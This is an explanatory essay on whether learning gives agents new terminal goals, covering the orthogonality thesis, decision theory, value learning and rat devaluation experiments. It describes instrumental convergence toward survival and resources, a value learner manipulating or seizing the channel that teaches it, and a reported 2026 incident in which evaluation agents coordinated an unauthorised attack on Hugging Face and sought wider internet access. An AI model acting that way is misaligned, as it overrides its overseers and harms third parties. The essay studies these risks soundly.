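# Does learning necessarily create new motivations in an intelligent agent?

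## What the claim says and the distinctions it depends on

In the philosophy of mind and the theory of artificial intelligence, some writers hold that any agent able to learn will come to want new things. Others hold that learning changes only the means an agent uses, not its ends. A precursor of this second view is David Hume's eighteenth-century position that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act unless some desire is already present. Much of the recent argument is about machines, because predicting how a very capable AI would behave requires deciding whether it would keep the goal its makers gave it.

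A carpenter may enter the trade for the wages. Fifteen years later, she has enough money to stop but keeps working because she has come to love the work. While learning the trade, she acquired a motivation she did not start with. A chess program can also learn, but its only goal is still to win. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch writes that every improvement in chess engines since Alan Turing's 1948 design has narrowed the search toward lines of play likely to reach one "immutable goal": checkmate or, failing that, a draw. A thinking player, by contrast, could decide mid-game that playing an interesting game matters more than winning, or could drop chess and invent something else.

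Both sides can accept these descriptions of the carpenter and the chess program, but they disagree about which one generalises. Perhaps learning gives any sufficiently intelligent agent new motivations, as it did the carpenter, and the chess program is an exception only because it is so limited. Or perhaps the carpenter's change is peculiar to humans, and an agent far more intelligent than the carpenter could learn without gaining new motivations, as the chess program does.

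### The basic terms

A motivation is any state of an agent that moves it to act toward an outcome, including goals, wants and values. A terminal goal (many writers say "final goal") is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it believes it leads to something else it wants. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people manufacture because it is useful and not because they love making it. In a well-functioning mind an instrumental goal lasts only while it is useful, so a rough test of whether a goal is terminal is to remove the payoff and see whether the agent carries on, as the carpenter does. The test is not perfect, since people also carry on out of habit or because they have not noticed that the payoff is gone.

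A world model is an agent's representation of what exists and of what its actions would cause. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a chess program, the numbers might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. For the imaginary paperclip-making AI common in this literature, the number is how many paperclips exist. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) points out that economists mostly treat the utility function as something that comes from outside their models and never changes. This is a modelling assumption, not evidence that real agents' goals stay fixed.

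Reward is a signal that a learning agent receives after acting and that strengthens the behaviour before it, such as a biscuit given to a dog for sitting. Reward is different from a goal, though the two are easily confused. Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imagined AI whose job is to promote some outcome X and whose memory unit records its progress. The AI discovers that it can write a huge number straight into the memory unit, and it stops promoting X. They think learning has not given the AI a new goal. On their reading, the designers were wrong about the goal from the start, because the AI was always pursuing the number and promoted X as a way of getting it.

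The carpenter's case can be explained the same way. Maybe she always wanted absorbing work and only learned at the bench what that was. Some agents also have conditional goals. An agent might want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has a proof, it will start behaving quite differently, though its utility function hasn't changed.

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who has written at length on AI goals, notes in *General purpose intelligence* that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions can be described as maximising some utility function. So with enough ingenuity, one can redescribe any history of changing wants as a single unchanging goal with many clauses. If one always does this, "learning never changes terminal goals" becomes true by definition. The question has content only if one specifies the agent's goal before the learning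 happens and then checks whether it has changed.

### What counts as learning

The word "learning" covers at least three different things. One is acquiring a fact, as when a carpenter finds out that oak swells in damp air and her world model changes. Another is acquiring a habit or skill, such as planing a board flat without thinking about it, which may involve no new fact that she could state. The third is the training of a neural network, which adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output for any given input. Training isn't restricted to changing what the network knows. Anything in the network that functions as a goal consists of the same parameters, so training can change that too.

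In people, learning a fact and being physically changed overlap, because every fact a person learns leaves some physical trace in the brain. In a language model, the two can be separated quite cleanly. The model can read a fact in a document that a user supplies, which leaves its parameters unchanged, or its developers can train the fact in. An experiment in which training changes what a system pursues therefore leaves open whether learning the facts alone would have done the same. Similarly, if a surgeon rearranged part of your brain while teaching you French, and you woke up with a passion for gardening, you would not attribute that passion to learning French.

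Some of the parties also define a learner more narrowly. Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations. No chess engine does this, so the chess engine isn't a counterexample to anything in that essay. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig makes a similar distinction in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). Totschnig's argument concerns only a general AI, one that develops an understanding of the world at large and of itself, which excludes a self-driving car that can learn only about road traffic.

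Narrowing the claim like this is fair unless the narrower class is "learners whose goals can change", which would make the claim trivially true. Those who reject the claim tend to use a deliberately minimal definition of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the word to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, whether or not those ends are sensible.

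### What learning might create

Suppose the carpenter learns that the timber yard closes at noon, so she now wants to be there by eleven. This new goal is instrumental, but instrumental goals are still motivations. If the claim means only that learning creates motivations of this kind, few people would dispute it. Even Bostrom, who firmly defends the independence of goals and intelligence, writes that an intelligent agent will "of course routinely want to change its subgoals" as it gains information.

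The claim becomes contentious when the new motivation is meant to be terminal. The carpenter's love of the work is the model case. She used to want the craft for the money, but now she would want it even if it paid nothing. Many loose arguments on this subject start from the fact that learners acquire new subgoals and end by assuming that they have acquired new terminal goals.

Learning can also change what an agent's existing goal picks out, without the agent adopting a new one. A sailor who thinks whales are fish vows to eat no fish. He later learns that whales are mammals and decides that he may eat them. The wording of the vow is the same and he still means to keep it, but his understanding of what it forbids has changed. Totschnig thinks that this will probably happen to any agent that learns from experience. Whether to call the result a new motivation is partly a question of words,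 and it hardly matters to anyone who has to live with the agent, because they care about what it does.

### How strong "necessarily" is

The claim that learning *necessarily* creates new terminal goals applies to every possible learner. A single learner that gained knowledge but never gained a new terminal goal would disprove it. That learner would not disprove the claim that learning usually has this effect, or that it has this effect in agents with our kind of brain and upbringing. Those claims are about how common the effect is and how human motivation works, and one unusual case settles neither. Examples also can't prove the necessary claim, since even many carpenters who came to love their trade would not show that every learner must gain a new terminal goal.

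The answer then depends largely on which learners count as possible. *General purpose intelligence* uses AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learner, as its extreme case. Up to a constant, AIXI reaches its goals better than any other agent, and its designer supplies its utility function. This seems enough to refute the claim that learning creates new motivations as a matter of strict logical necessity. But no computer could run AIXI, so a defender can fall back on the different and more interesting claim that no learner that could exist in our world keeps its goals.

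Few of the writers who expect goals to change claim that learning must change them in every intelligent agent. Totschnig concludes that a general AI "may very well" come to modify its final goal, though parts of the supporting argument are worded much more strongly. Deutsch comes closer to claiming necessity. He writes, "Objectives are ideas like any others", and argues that a mind seeking understanding creates and revises them as it goes. If he is right, this applies to every thinking being.

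In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the word "inevitablist" for claims about what every AI must end up wanting. One example is that any AI, whatever its makers intended, will end up pursuing only its own survival. Another is that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect, find the goal stupid and start caring for all sapient life. Both examples specify the goal the AI will end up with, but the claim that learning creates new motivations doesn't have to. Armstrong repeats an online commentator's joke question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The question works well against people who expect intelligence to bring morality with it, but not against someone who predicts that the chess computer will develop some new goal and doesn't say which.

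### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement of the opposing view is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that nearly any degree of intelligence can in principle go together with nearly any final goal. For example, a superintelligence could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on a beach.

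The word "nearly" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be less intelligent will probably not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Suppose aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. The weak form is that, since the problem can be solved, there is some possible agent that makes paperclips because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own workings, and that wanting paperclips for their own sake makes the problem no harder than wanting them for the money. Yudkowsky does not think that every design can have every goal, however. AIXI-tl, a computable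 relative of AIXI, can care only about its sensory input, such as a reward signal.

Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" differently. In their weak form, almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is sustainable in some environment. In their strong form, it is sustainable in every environment, including one full of powerful rivals who might give an agent reasons to change its goals. They reject only the strong form. Readers who see the phrase "a counterexample to strong orthogonality" therefore have to check whose version is meant.

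On either version, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not whether an agent's goals stay the same as it gets smarter. Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* treats it as a thesis about possible states and explicitly sets aside the idea that goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense". An example from *Orthogonality*, also on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, happens to illustrate the difference. One person learns carpentry to get a table, and a neighbour learns it because the activity is pleasant. Both people are plainly possible, but that doesn't settle whether one could turn into the other after fifteen years of carpentry.

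The orthogonality thesis does not imply that agents keep their goals. Suppose every agent woke each morning with its intelligence intact and a new terminal goal drawn at random. Every pairing of intelligence and goal would eventually occur, as the thesis allows, but no agent would have a lasting goal. So someone can accept orthogonality and still believe that learning keeps changing what agents want. Yudkowsky's strong form does have some bearing on whether goals last, because evidence that agents have special trouble holding on to any goal except kindness would count against it. But it implies at most that an agent could keep its goal. The conclusion that intelligent agents in general will keep theirs requires a further premise, usually the goal-preservation argument: a rational agent will not change its terminal goal, because the change is a loss by that goal's own standard.

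### Who is on which side

Bostrom accepts the goal-preservation argument but lists exceptions. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a version of it in 2008, before Bostrom's paper. Yudkowsky has defended it since 2001 and is probably the most insistent of the three.

Against them, Totschnig holds that a general AI's growing understanding of the world can change both what its goal means to it and whether it regards the goal as valid. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen takes the same side, as do the followers of Deutsch, who call themselves critical rationalists after the philosophy of Karl Popper. In *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, a critic who posts as EpistemicHope summarised their position, apparently to their satisfaction, as the view that a creative mind's goals are ideas among its other ideas, and that it criticises and improves them. EpistemicHope agrees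 with much of this, and expects AI systems to change their goals over time more readily than people do, since they will be able to rewrite their own code. But EpistemicHope questions where the standards for criticising a goal could come from, if not from other goals that the agent already has.

The physicist Max Tegmark's position is harder to classify. In *Life 3.0* (2017), in a passage that Totschnig quotes, he wrote only that there "may be hints" that the tendency to change goals grows with intelligence.

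## Learning facts under a fixed goal

Tegmark's hint concerns what tends to happen to goals as agents get smarter. The stronger claim, that learning *must* add terminal goals, has long had a good counterexample in decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. An expected-utility agent keeps its beliefs separate from its preferences, and learning changes only the beliefs.

### The expected-utility agent

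The agent's beliefs take the form of probabilities, P, and its preferences over outcomes are a utility function, U. To rate an act, the agent takes each outcome the act might have, multiplies the outcome's utility by its probability given the act, and adds up the products:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

The agent then picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes outcomes as the objects of non-instrumental preference and acts as the objects of instrumental preference. So U measures how much the agent wants each outcome for its own sake, and EU measures how much it wants each act for the outcomes the act may lead to.

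The agent learns by a rule called conditionalisation. When it becomes certain of some fact, its new probability for anything else is its old probability given that fact, which it can calculate with Bayes' rule. The calculation uses only probabilities and does not involve U.

Suppose a courier robot has to get a parcel across a river and has time for one attempt. Delivering the parcel is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. The bridge is open with probability 0.8. The robot can get through the tunnel with probability 0.5, or 0.85 if it buys a pass, which costs 0.1 whether or not the parcel arrives. The tunnel with a pass is worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, which is less than the bridge's 0.8, so the robot heads for the bridge and has no reason to buy a pass.

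Next the robot learns that the bridge is closed. Its best remaining option is the tunnel with a pass, which is worth 0.75, compared with 0.5 without one, so it now wants a pass. Later it learns that the tunnel's rules have been relaxed and 85% of travellers without a pass get through. The robot would now lose 0.1 by getting a pass and gain nothing, so it stops wanting one.

| Act | At the start | Bridge closed | Tunnel rules relaxed |
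|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | **0.8** | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel without a pass | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.85** |
| Tunnel with a pass | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.75 |

Uncertain news can also change which route the robot wants to take. Suppose it hears that the bridge is closed from a passing driver who is right nine times out of ten, whether the bridge is open or not. The chance that the bridge is open and the driver is wrong is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance that it is closed and the driver is right is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that the bridge is open therefore falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. The robot wants the pass whenever this probability is below 0.75, so it now wants the pass.

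The robot has acquired a new motivation, as anyone who saw it queuing at the ticket office would say, but the numbers in U are the same as before it heard about the bridge.

### Removing the belief

Removing an agent's belief in a payoff is a better test of whether a goal is terminal than removing the payoff itself, because the agent may not notice that the payoff is gone. A purely instrumental want disappears with the belief behind it. The robot wanted the pass only because it believed the pass would improve its chances, so it stopped wanting the pass when it stopped believing this. The carpenter, by contrast, still loves her work even when she knows she no longer needs the money.

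In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen gives a real example of a learned instrumental want. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, started with only the rules of chess and played against itself for a few hours. Petersen says it learned that games go better if it keeps its queen, and so came to value the queen above the knights. But it will give up the queen at once if that wins the game.

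Petersen also explains why learning can revise such wants so easily. An instrumental goal is partly a belief. "Gather the purple berries" is an instruction, but relative to the goal of staying fed it is also a hypothesis about what is nourishing. Evidence that the berries are poisonous would refute that hypothesis, and the agent would then drop the goal of gathering them.

The test needs care in practice because a want may rest on several beliefs. If the pass also got the robot into a warm depot where its battery lasted longer, the robot might still want the pass after the news about the tunnel. The test also assumes that an agent works out its wants again when its beliefs change, but many agents store their wants and keep acting on them after the reason has gone.

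We can also test delivery itself by telling the robot that the customer has emigrated and that nobody will ever open the parcel. If it still delivers the parcel, it wants delivery for its own sake. If it turns back, delivery was only a means to something else, perhaps a satisfied customer, and the number 1 in the example was shorthand for how likely delivery was to achieve that.

In the statistician Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, U applies to a bottom layer of ultimate outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version has no such layer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that Jeffrey's formula makes the desirability of anything an average over the different ways it could come true, each of which can itself be an uncertain prospect with further ways of coming true. In Jeffrey's version, a new fact can therefore change how desirable almost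 anything is, including "the parcel arrives". This does not show that learning creates terminal goals, but it does show that the clean split between a fixed U and a changing P is an assumption of Savage's theory. A modeller who prefers Jeffrey's has to specify separately which desires are basic.

### Wants that almost any goal produces

The robot's wish for a pass was specific to its route. Other instrumental wants arise in agents with unrelated terminal goals, because the same things are useful to all of them. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He argues that as agents learn how the world works, a wide range of them will find reasons to stay in existence, protect their terminal goals from change, improve their reasoning and technology, and acquire resources.

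The want for knowledge is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the courier could ring the bridge-keeper before setting out. With probability 0.8 it would hear that the bridge was open and deliver the parcel for certain, and with probability 0.2 it would hear that the bridge was closed and use the tunnel with a pass, worth 0.75. The expected value with the call is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95, compared with 0.8 without it. So the robot, which has no curiosity, would give up as much as 0.15 of expected value to find out about the bridge. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that an agent that maximises expected utility will always look at free evidence that might bear on its decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this result.

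Survival works in much the same way. An agent that wants something to happen next year can usually do more about it if it is still running then. Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives", which makes them sound like hunger. Bostrom objected to the name by comparing them to filing a tax return, which few people have anything like an urge to do, though most people's goals would suffer if they didn't. Hibbard (2014) went further and argued that these are better described as unintended instrumental actions than as goals, since the only goal of a utility-maximising agent is to maximise expected utility.

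Resources are the most worrying case, because even a modest goal can use a great many of them. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still reduce the small chance that it miscounted, so it checks, then checks again with better instruments. Each check helps less than the one before. But if checking uses up nothing the agent cares about and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

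These wants are common but not universal, and Bostrom lists many exceptions. Information that could never change a decision is of no use to the agent, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much knowledge of its own. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. An agent that arrives after its rivals have taken everything may find that expanding isn't worth the effort.

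Even so, a convergent want can matter as much as a new terminal goal to someone in the agent's way. By the test above, an agent's interest in survival is instrumental if it would vanish once the agent stopped believing that survival was useful. But survival is nearly always useful, so a well-informed agent will hardly ever stop believing that it is, and in practice its interest in survival will be about as permanent as a terminal goal.

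Good behaviour can also be instrumental, in which case the test is even less reassuring. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people because this helps it calculate more digits. If it learned that it could calculate more by getting rid of them, it would immediately stop cooperating, even though its terminal goal had stayed the same.

Something like convergence has already appeared in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation set up an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident with colleagues from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, said in an interview that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it was generally useful. Their task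 instructions did not tell them to seek it. This behaviour fits Bostrom's prediction, but it does not show that the agents wanted access only as a means to other goals, because training might also have given them a standing preference for access and freedom of action.

### Agents that learn what to value

So far U has been a list somebody wrote in advance. A harder case for the fixed-goal view is an agent whose whole purpose is to find out what it should want. AI researchers have proposed such agents because nobody knows how to write a complete list of human values, and a machine might do better at learning them.

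The AI researcher Daniel Dewey gave an early formal proposal. An agent trained by reward, Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued, has the goal of getting reward, which is not what its makers want. His alternative, the value learner, starts out not knowing its utility function and gathers evidence about it. The designers supply the account of what counts as evidence. In a later formula by Armstrong, such an agent rates an act like this:

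Value(act) = Σ P(w | e, act) × [ Σ P(C(u) | w) × u(w) ]

Here w is a complete way the world might turn out, and e is the evidence so far. Each u is a candidate utility function, and C(u) is the statement that u is the correct one. In the square brackets, the agent scores w by every candidate and averages the scores, weighting each by the probability, in that world, that the candidate is correct. The outer sum then averages over worlds, as in the ordinary formula.

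The post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates Dewey's agent with a drone that can take your sandwich to your workplace or your home. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to your wanting the sandwich at home. If it flies straight there, its expected score is 0.6. If it can ask you first without losing any score, its expected score is 1, because it can then deliver to whichever place you name. If you answer "work", all the weight goes to the candidate that favours your workplace, so the drone flies there and would score nothing by going to your home.

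The drone has not acquired a new terminal goal, because its interest in your office depends on a belief. If it learns that the message came from a colleague playing a joke, it will lose that interest. Throughout, the drone keeps the rule that your answers are evidence about where sandwiches ought to go, written P(C(u) | w), and this rule serves as its fixed goal. A second drone with the same candidates that treats your doctor's advice as the evidence may respond to the same morning's events by going home without a sandwich. Learning about sandwiches will not make either drone adopt the other's rule.

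Bostrom's example, which Petersen discusses, is an agent told to carry out whatever values are written in a sealed envelope. It might be 3% confident in one candidate set of values and 17% confident in another, and it acts on the average of the candidates, weighted by its confidence in each. It revises those percentages as it learns more about the person who wrote the values down. Bostrom concedes that the agent has one unchanging final goal, and that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal".

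Petersen thinks this holds beyond the example, and gives a general argument descended from Aristotle and Hume. A hammer blow that happened to improve someone's thinking would not count as learning, because learning requires a system to correct itself. Self-correction requires some measure of error, which presupposes a standard. So if an agent learns a better "final" goal, it must have judged the old goal against a standard, and that standard was the real final goal all along.

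The argument is good, but it shows at most that no agent can *learn* a terminal goal in Petersen's demanding sense of the word. As an agent learns other things, the process that corrects its beliefs might still alter its terminal goals by accident.

Petersen leaves some room for learning final goals when those goals are vague. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, seems to give up hoarding money for the sake of spreading good cheer. One could also say that he had always wanted to be happy and was badly mistaken about how to be. In Petersen's view, filling in a vague goal is a real and important way of learning what to value.

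His other example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Petersen invents scores for each. Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins 69 to 61. Raiffa and his wife actually scored ten objectives, then acted for a week as though the decision were final, to see how they slept.

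Whether someone in Raiffa's position ends up with a new terminal goal depends on whether his existing desires already settled which weights were right, which the arithmetic doesn't show. If they did, the week of sleep was evidence about them, and he found out what he had wanted all along. But if nothing about him settled the weights beforehand, deliberating created a new preference. Petersen leans toward the first reading. He suggests that such a reasoner's true fixed goal is to make all its beliefs and aims fit together as well as possible, though he grants that it must start with some particular aims.

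### Learning someone else's goal

Value learning takes a more practical form when the values belong to a particular person. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot the fixed objective of maximising reward *for the human* and lets it learn what the human finds rewarding. The paper points out that the robot should not simply adopt the goals it infers. For example, a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself.

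Formally, this is a game between two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on a parameter, θ, which describes the human's preferences. The human knows θ, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. In one example, they are making office supplies, and a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human can make two items. The robot can make 50 of each kind, or 90 of one kind.

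Suppose the robot considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, so its average estimate is ½. It expects 50 from making 50 of each and only 45 from making 90 paperclips, so it makes 50 of each. But if it first sees the human make two paperclips, and assumes that she made what she liked best, then θ must be at least ½ and the average estimate rises to ¾. The robot now expects 67.5 from making 90 paperclips, so it makes those instead, only because its belief about her preferences has changed.

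Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human who acts as if she were working alone is not always the best teacher for a robot. If she values a paperclip at θ = 0.51 and a staple at 0.49, she slightly prefers making two paperclips to making one of each. But making two paperclips would prompt the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She would do better to make one of each, provided the robot understands that it should then make 50 of each.

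The model assumes that θ is static, meaning that the human's preferences do not change while the robot is learning them. If people's terminal goals do change as they learn, as the carpenter's did, then a robot of this design is trying to learn something that changes, even though its own goal of serving the human stays the same.

### When the learner steers the lesson

An agent that is still learning its values acts on the ones it has so far, which gives it a chance to influence what it will learn. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) notes that the agent could ask leading questions, pick the people most likely to give the answer it wants, or wait to ask until they are tired. In extreme cases, it could bribe them, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself.

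In his deliberately silly example, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is good or that causing deaths is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask its programmer which view is right. Each cake counts 1 if cakes are good, and each death counts 1 if deaths are good.

Suppose the designers carelessly have the agent judge its future acts by its present values. If it asks, it will either hear "cake" and bake one cake, which scores ½ by its present mixture of values, or hear "death" and cause three deaths, which scores 1½. Asking therefore scores 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1½ for certain. The agent doesn't ask, because its future self would act on values to which its present self gives only half weight.

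Armstrong's formula above avoids this mistake. A cake baked in a world where cakes are good scores a full 1, and three deaths in a world where deaths are good score 3. Asking is then worth 2 on average, compared with 1½ for not asking, so the agent asks.

A subtler problem remains when the agent has worked out that the programmer would answer "cake". Asking now leads to one cake and a score of 1. Not asking leaves the agent at 50–50, so it can cause three deaths and score 1½. Again it prefers not to hear the answer. If cakes had been the easy option, it would have preferred to ask.

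The problem is that the agent knows what it would come to value but doesn't value it yet. A rule for ordinary beliefs forbids this kind of gap. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have tomorrow, so if you are sure that tomorrow's evidence will convince you of something, you should already be convinced. Armstrong wants the same rule to apply to values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". Under this rule, no action available to the agent may change the *expected* probability that a given utility function is correct. Asking a real question can still raise or lower the actual probability a lot, as long as the agent can't predict the direction.

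Even this leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be the easy option, and expects to hear that whichever is harder is the right one. Cake and death both stay at 50% throughout, so the rule holds, yet the agent would still rather not know. The rule therefore has to hold given any further fact, h:

E[ P(C(u) | h, act) ] = P(C(u) | h)

An agent that satisfies both formulas gains nothing by influencing what it learns. But Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

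Armstrong therefore offers a second, cruder remedy, which is to make the agent indifferent to having its values changed. The agent maximises utility function u until an approved signal arrives, then switches to v. At the switch, the design adds a constant to the agent's score that exactly offsets the change. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps u and 3 points' worth of v if it switches. After the switch its score is v − 3 + 10, so it expects 10 either way and has no reason to provoke or prevent the signal. Armstrong notes that such an agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for the tiniest gain in what it values now. It may also have no motive to keep the switching machinery in working order.

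This second design bears on whether learning necessarily creates new motivations, though Armstrong did not have that question in mind. His indifferent agent changes its terminal goal. It pursues u before the signal and v afterwards, and it does not pursue v as a means to u. Calling this a single unchanging goal with a switch in it would make the question empty, because any change of goal could be described that way. So an engineer could coherently design an agent whose terminal goals change when it receives a certain message, or one whose terminal goals never change.

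### What the fixed-goal model assumes

The courier example alone refutes the claim that every learner must acquire new terminal goals, because the courier learns and keeps its goal. Unlike AIXI, it could run on a laptop.

A defender of the claim can still reply that the courier is too simple to count as a mind in Deutsch's sense or a general AI in Totschnig's. The better argument for this reply is that a general intelligence learns kinds of things that the courier never does. Pointing out that it considers more outcomes doesn't help, since the same formula works for ten outcomes or ten billion.

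The formula requires a complete list of possible outcomes before the learning starts. Suppose the courier discovers that a parcel's contents can be scanned and printed out on the far bank. If that outcome was never on the list, it has no prior probability to update by Bayes' rule and no utility under U. Decision theorists call this problem unawareness. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed that when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the old ones should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Some philosophers dispute this rule, and it covers only beliefs, so the utility of the printed copy has to be set some other way.

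The other assumption is that the agent has a separate U to begin with. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes "by fiat" that its model has an explicit utility function, which may be hand-written or learned from data. According to *agi will have learnt utility functions*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, there has been much debate over whether advanced AI systems will be "wrapper minds", agents that maximise a fixed utility function which no feedback can change. An engineer who writes U by hand can store it separately so that learning does not change it. In an animal, or in a neural network shaped entirely by training, nobody has stored the goals separately, so whether learning changes them has to be tested by experiment.

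## How things that predict reward come to be wanted for themselves

Psychologists have run many experiments of this kind on rats, usually by teaching an animal to want something and then removing the reason for wanting it. Interpreting the results requires some idea of how an agent could come to want a thing without any belief about what it is good for. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents with rewards, has a precise account of how this can happen.

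### How value spreads backwards from a reward

In temporal-difference learning, an agent keeps a number, V(s), for each situation s. This learned value is its estimate of how much reward will follow from s, with later rewards counting for less. When the agent moves from s to the next situation, s′, and receives reward r on the way, it revises its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket contains the prediction error, which is what the agent got minus what it expected. What it got is the reward plus γ times the value of the situation it has reached, where γ discounts that value because it lies a step in the future. The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves. The agent can learn before the final reward arrives because V(s′) estimates the rewards still to come.

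Suppose a light comes on, the light leads to a token, and the token leads to food worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let the light and the token both start with a value of 0. The agent updates the light first because the light comes first. On the first trial, the token has no value yet, so the light stays at 0, and then the token rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light leads to a token worth 0.5, so the light rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. After the third trial, someone makes the food worthless.

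| After trial | Food is worth | Light | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.619 | 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.506 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.352 | 0.109 |

On trial 4 the agent gets nothing for its token, yet the token keeps half its value. The light's value goes up, because the agent updated it from the token's old value of 0.875 before discovering that the food was no good. If the agent could get a token by pressing a lever, and the effort had a value of −0.2, it would still press after trial 4 and stop only after trial 5.

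An agent that plans from a world model instead works out each time that the light leads to the token and the token to food. Once it learns that the food is worthless, the values of the light and the token drop to 0 without further trials. Researchers call this kind of agent model-based and the other kind model-free.

The update rule has a parallel in animal brains. Dopamine neurons respond at first to an unexpected reward and later to the cue that predicts it, and *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* notes that the rule's prediction error shifts in the same way.

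### What rats do when the food goes bad

Experiments can test which kind of agent rats resemble. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first experiment of this type, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats also had pellets and injections, but at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever, but it no longer delivered pellets.

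Withholding pellets during the test is essential to the design, because a rat that received a nasty pellet could learn right then that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without pellets, the rats had to rely on what they already knew, and those that associated pellets with illness pressed less. A pure temporal-difference learner would have pressed as much as before, because none of its presses had ever led to anything bad.

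Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed the lever less after the food lost its value, but heavily trained rats kept pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that this result has been replicated many times. Dickinson argued in 1985 that the steady pace of pressing, rather than the amount of training, causes this persistence. On his account, heavily trained rats press so steadily that they no longer experience any connection between pressing more and getting more food. Even brief training can produce the same persistence if the rate of pressing has little effect on the rate of reward.

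*On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports a later result that fits this explanation. Rats worked for alcohol on a schedule that tied reward to the number of presses. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed the alcohol lever less if they had just had free access to alcohol. Individual rats varied, with some becoming more sensitive to this free access over time and others less. Long practice therefore does not inevitably make a behaviour independent of its goal.

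It is also doubtful whether the heavily trained rats had acquired a new goal. A rat that presses a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat does not want the pellets. It may not want anything, if the sight of the lever triggers the pressing without any thought of the outcome.

Balleine and colleagues' own experiments show something closer to a want that persists after the reason for it has gone. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single session in which this earned the rats sucrose solution, the experimenters injected eight of them with lithium chloride immediately and the other eight six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the first eight performed the second action less often than the others did, but performed the first action just as often.

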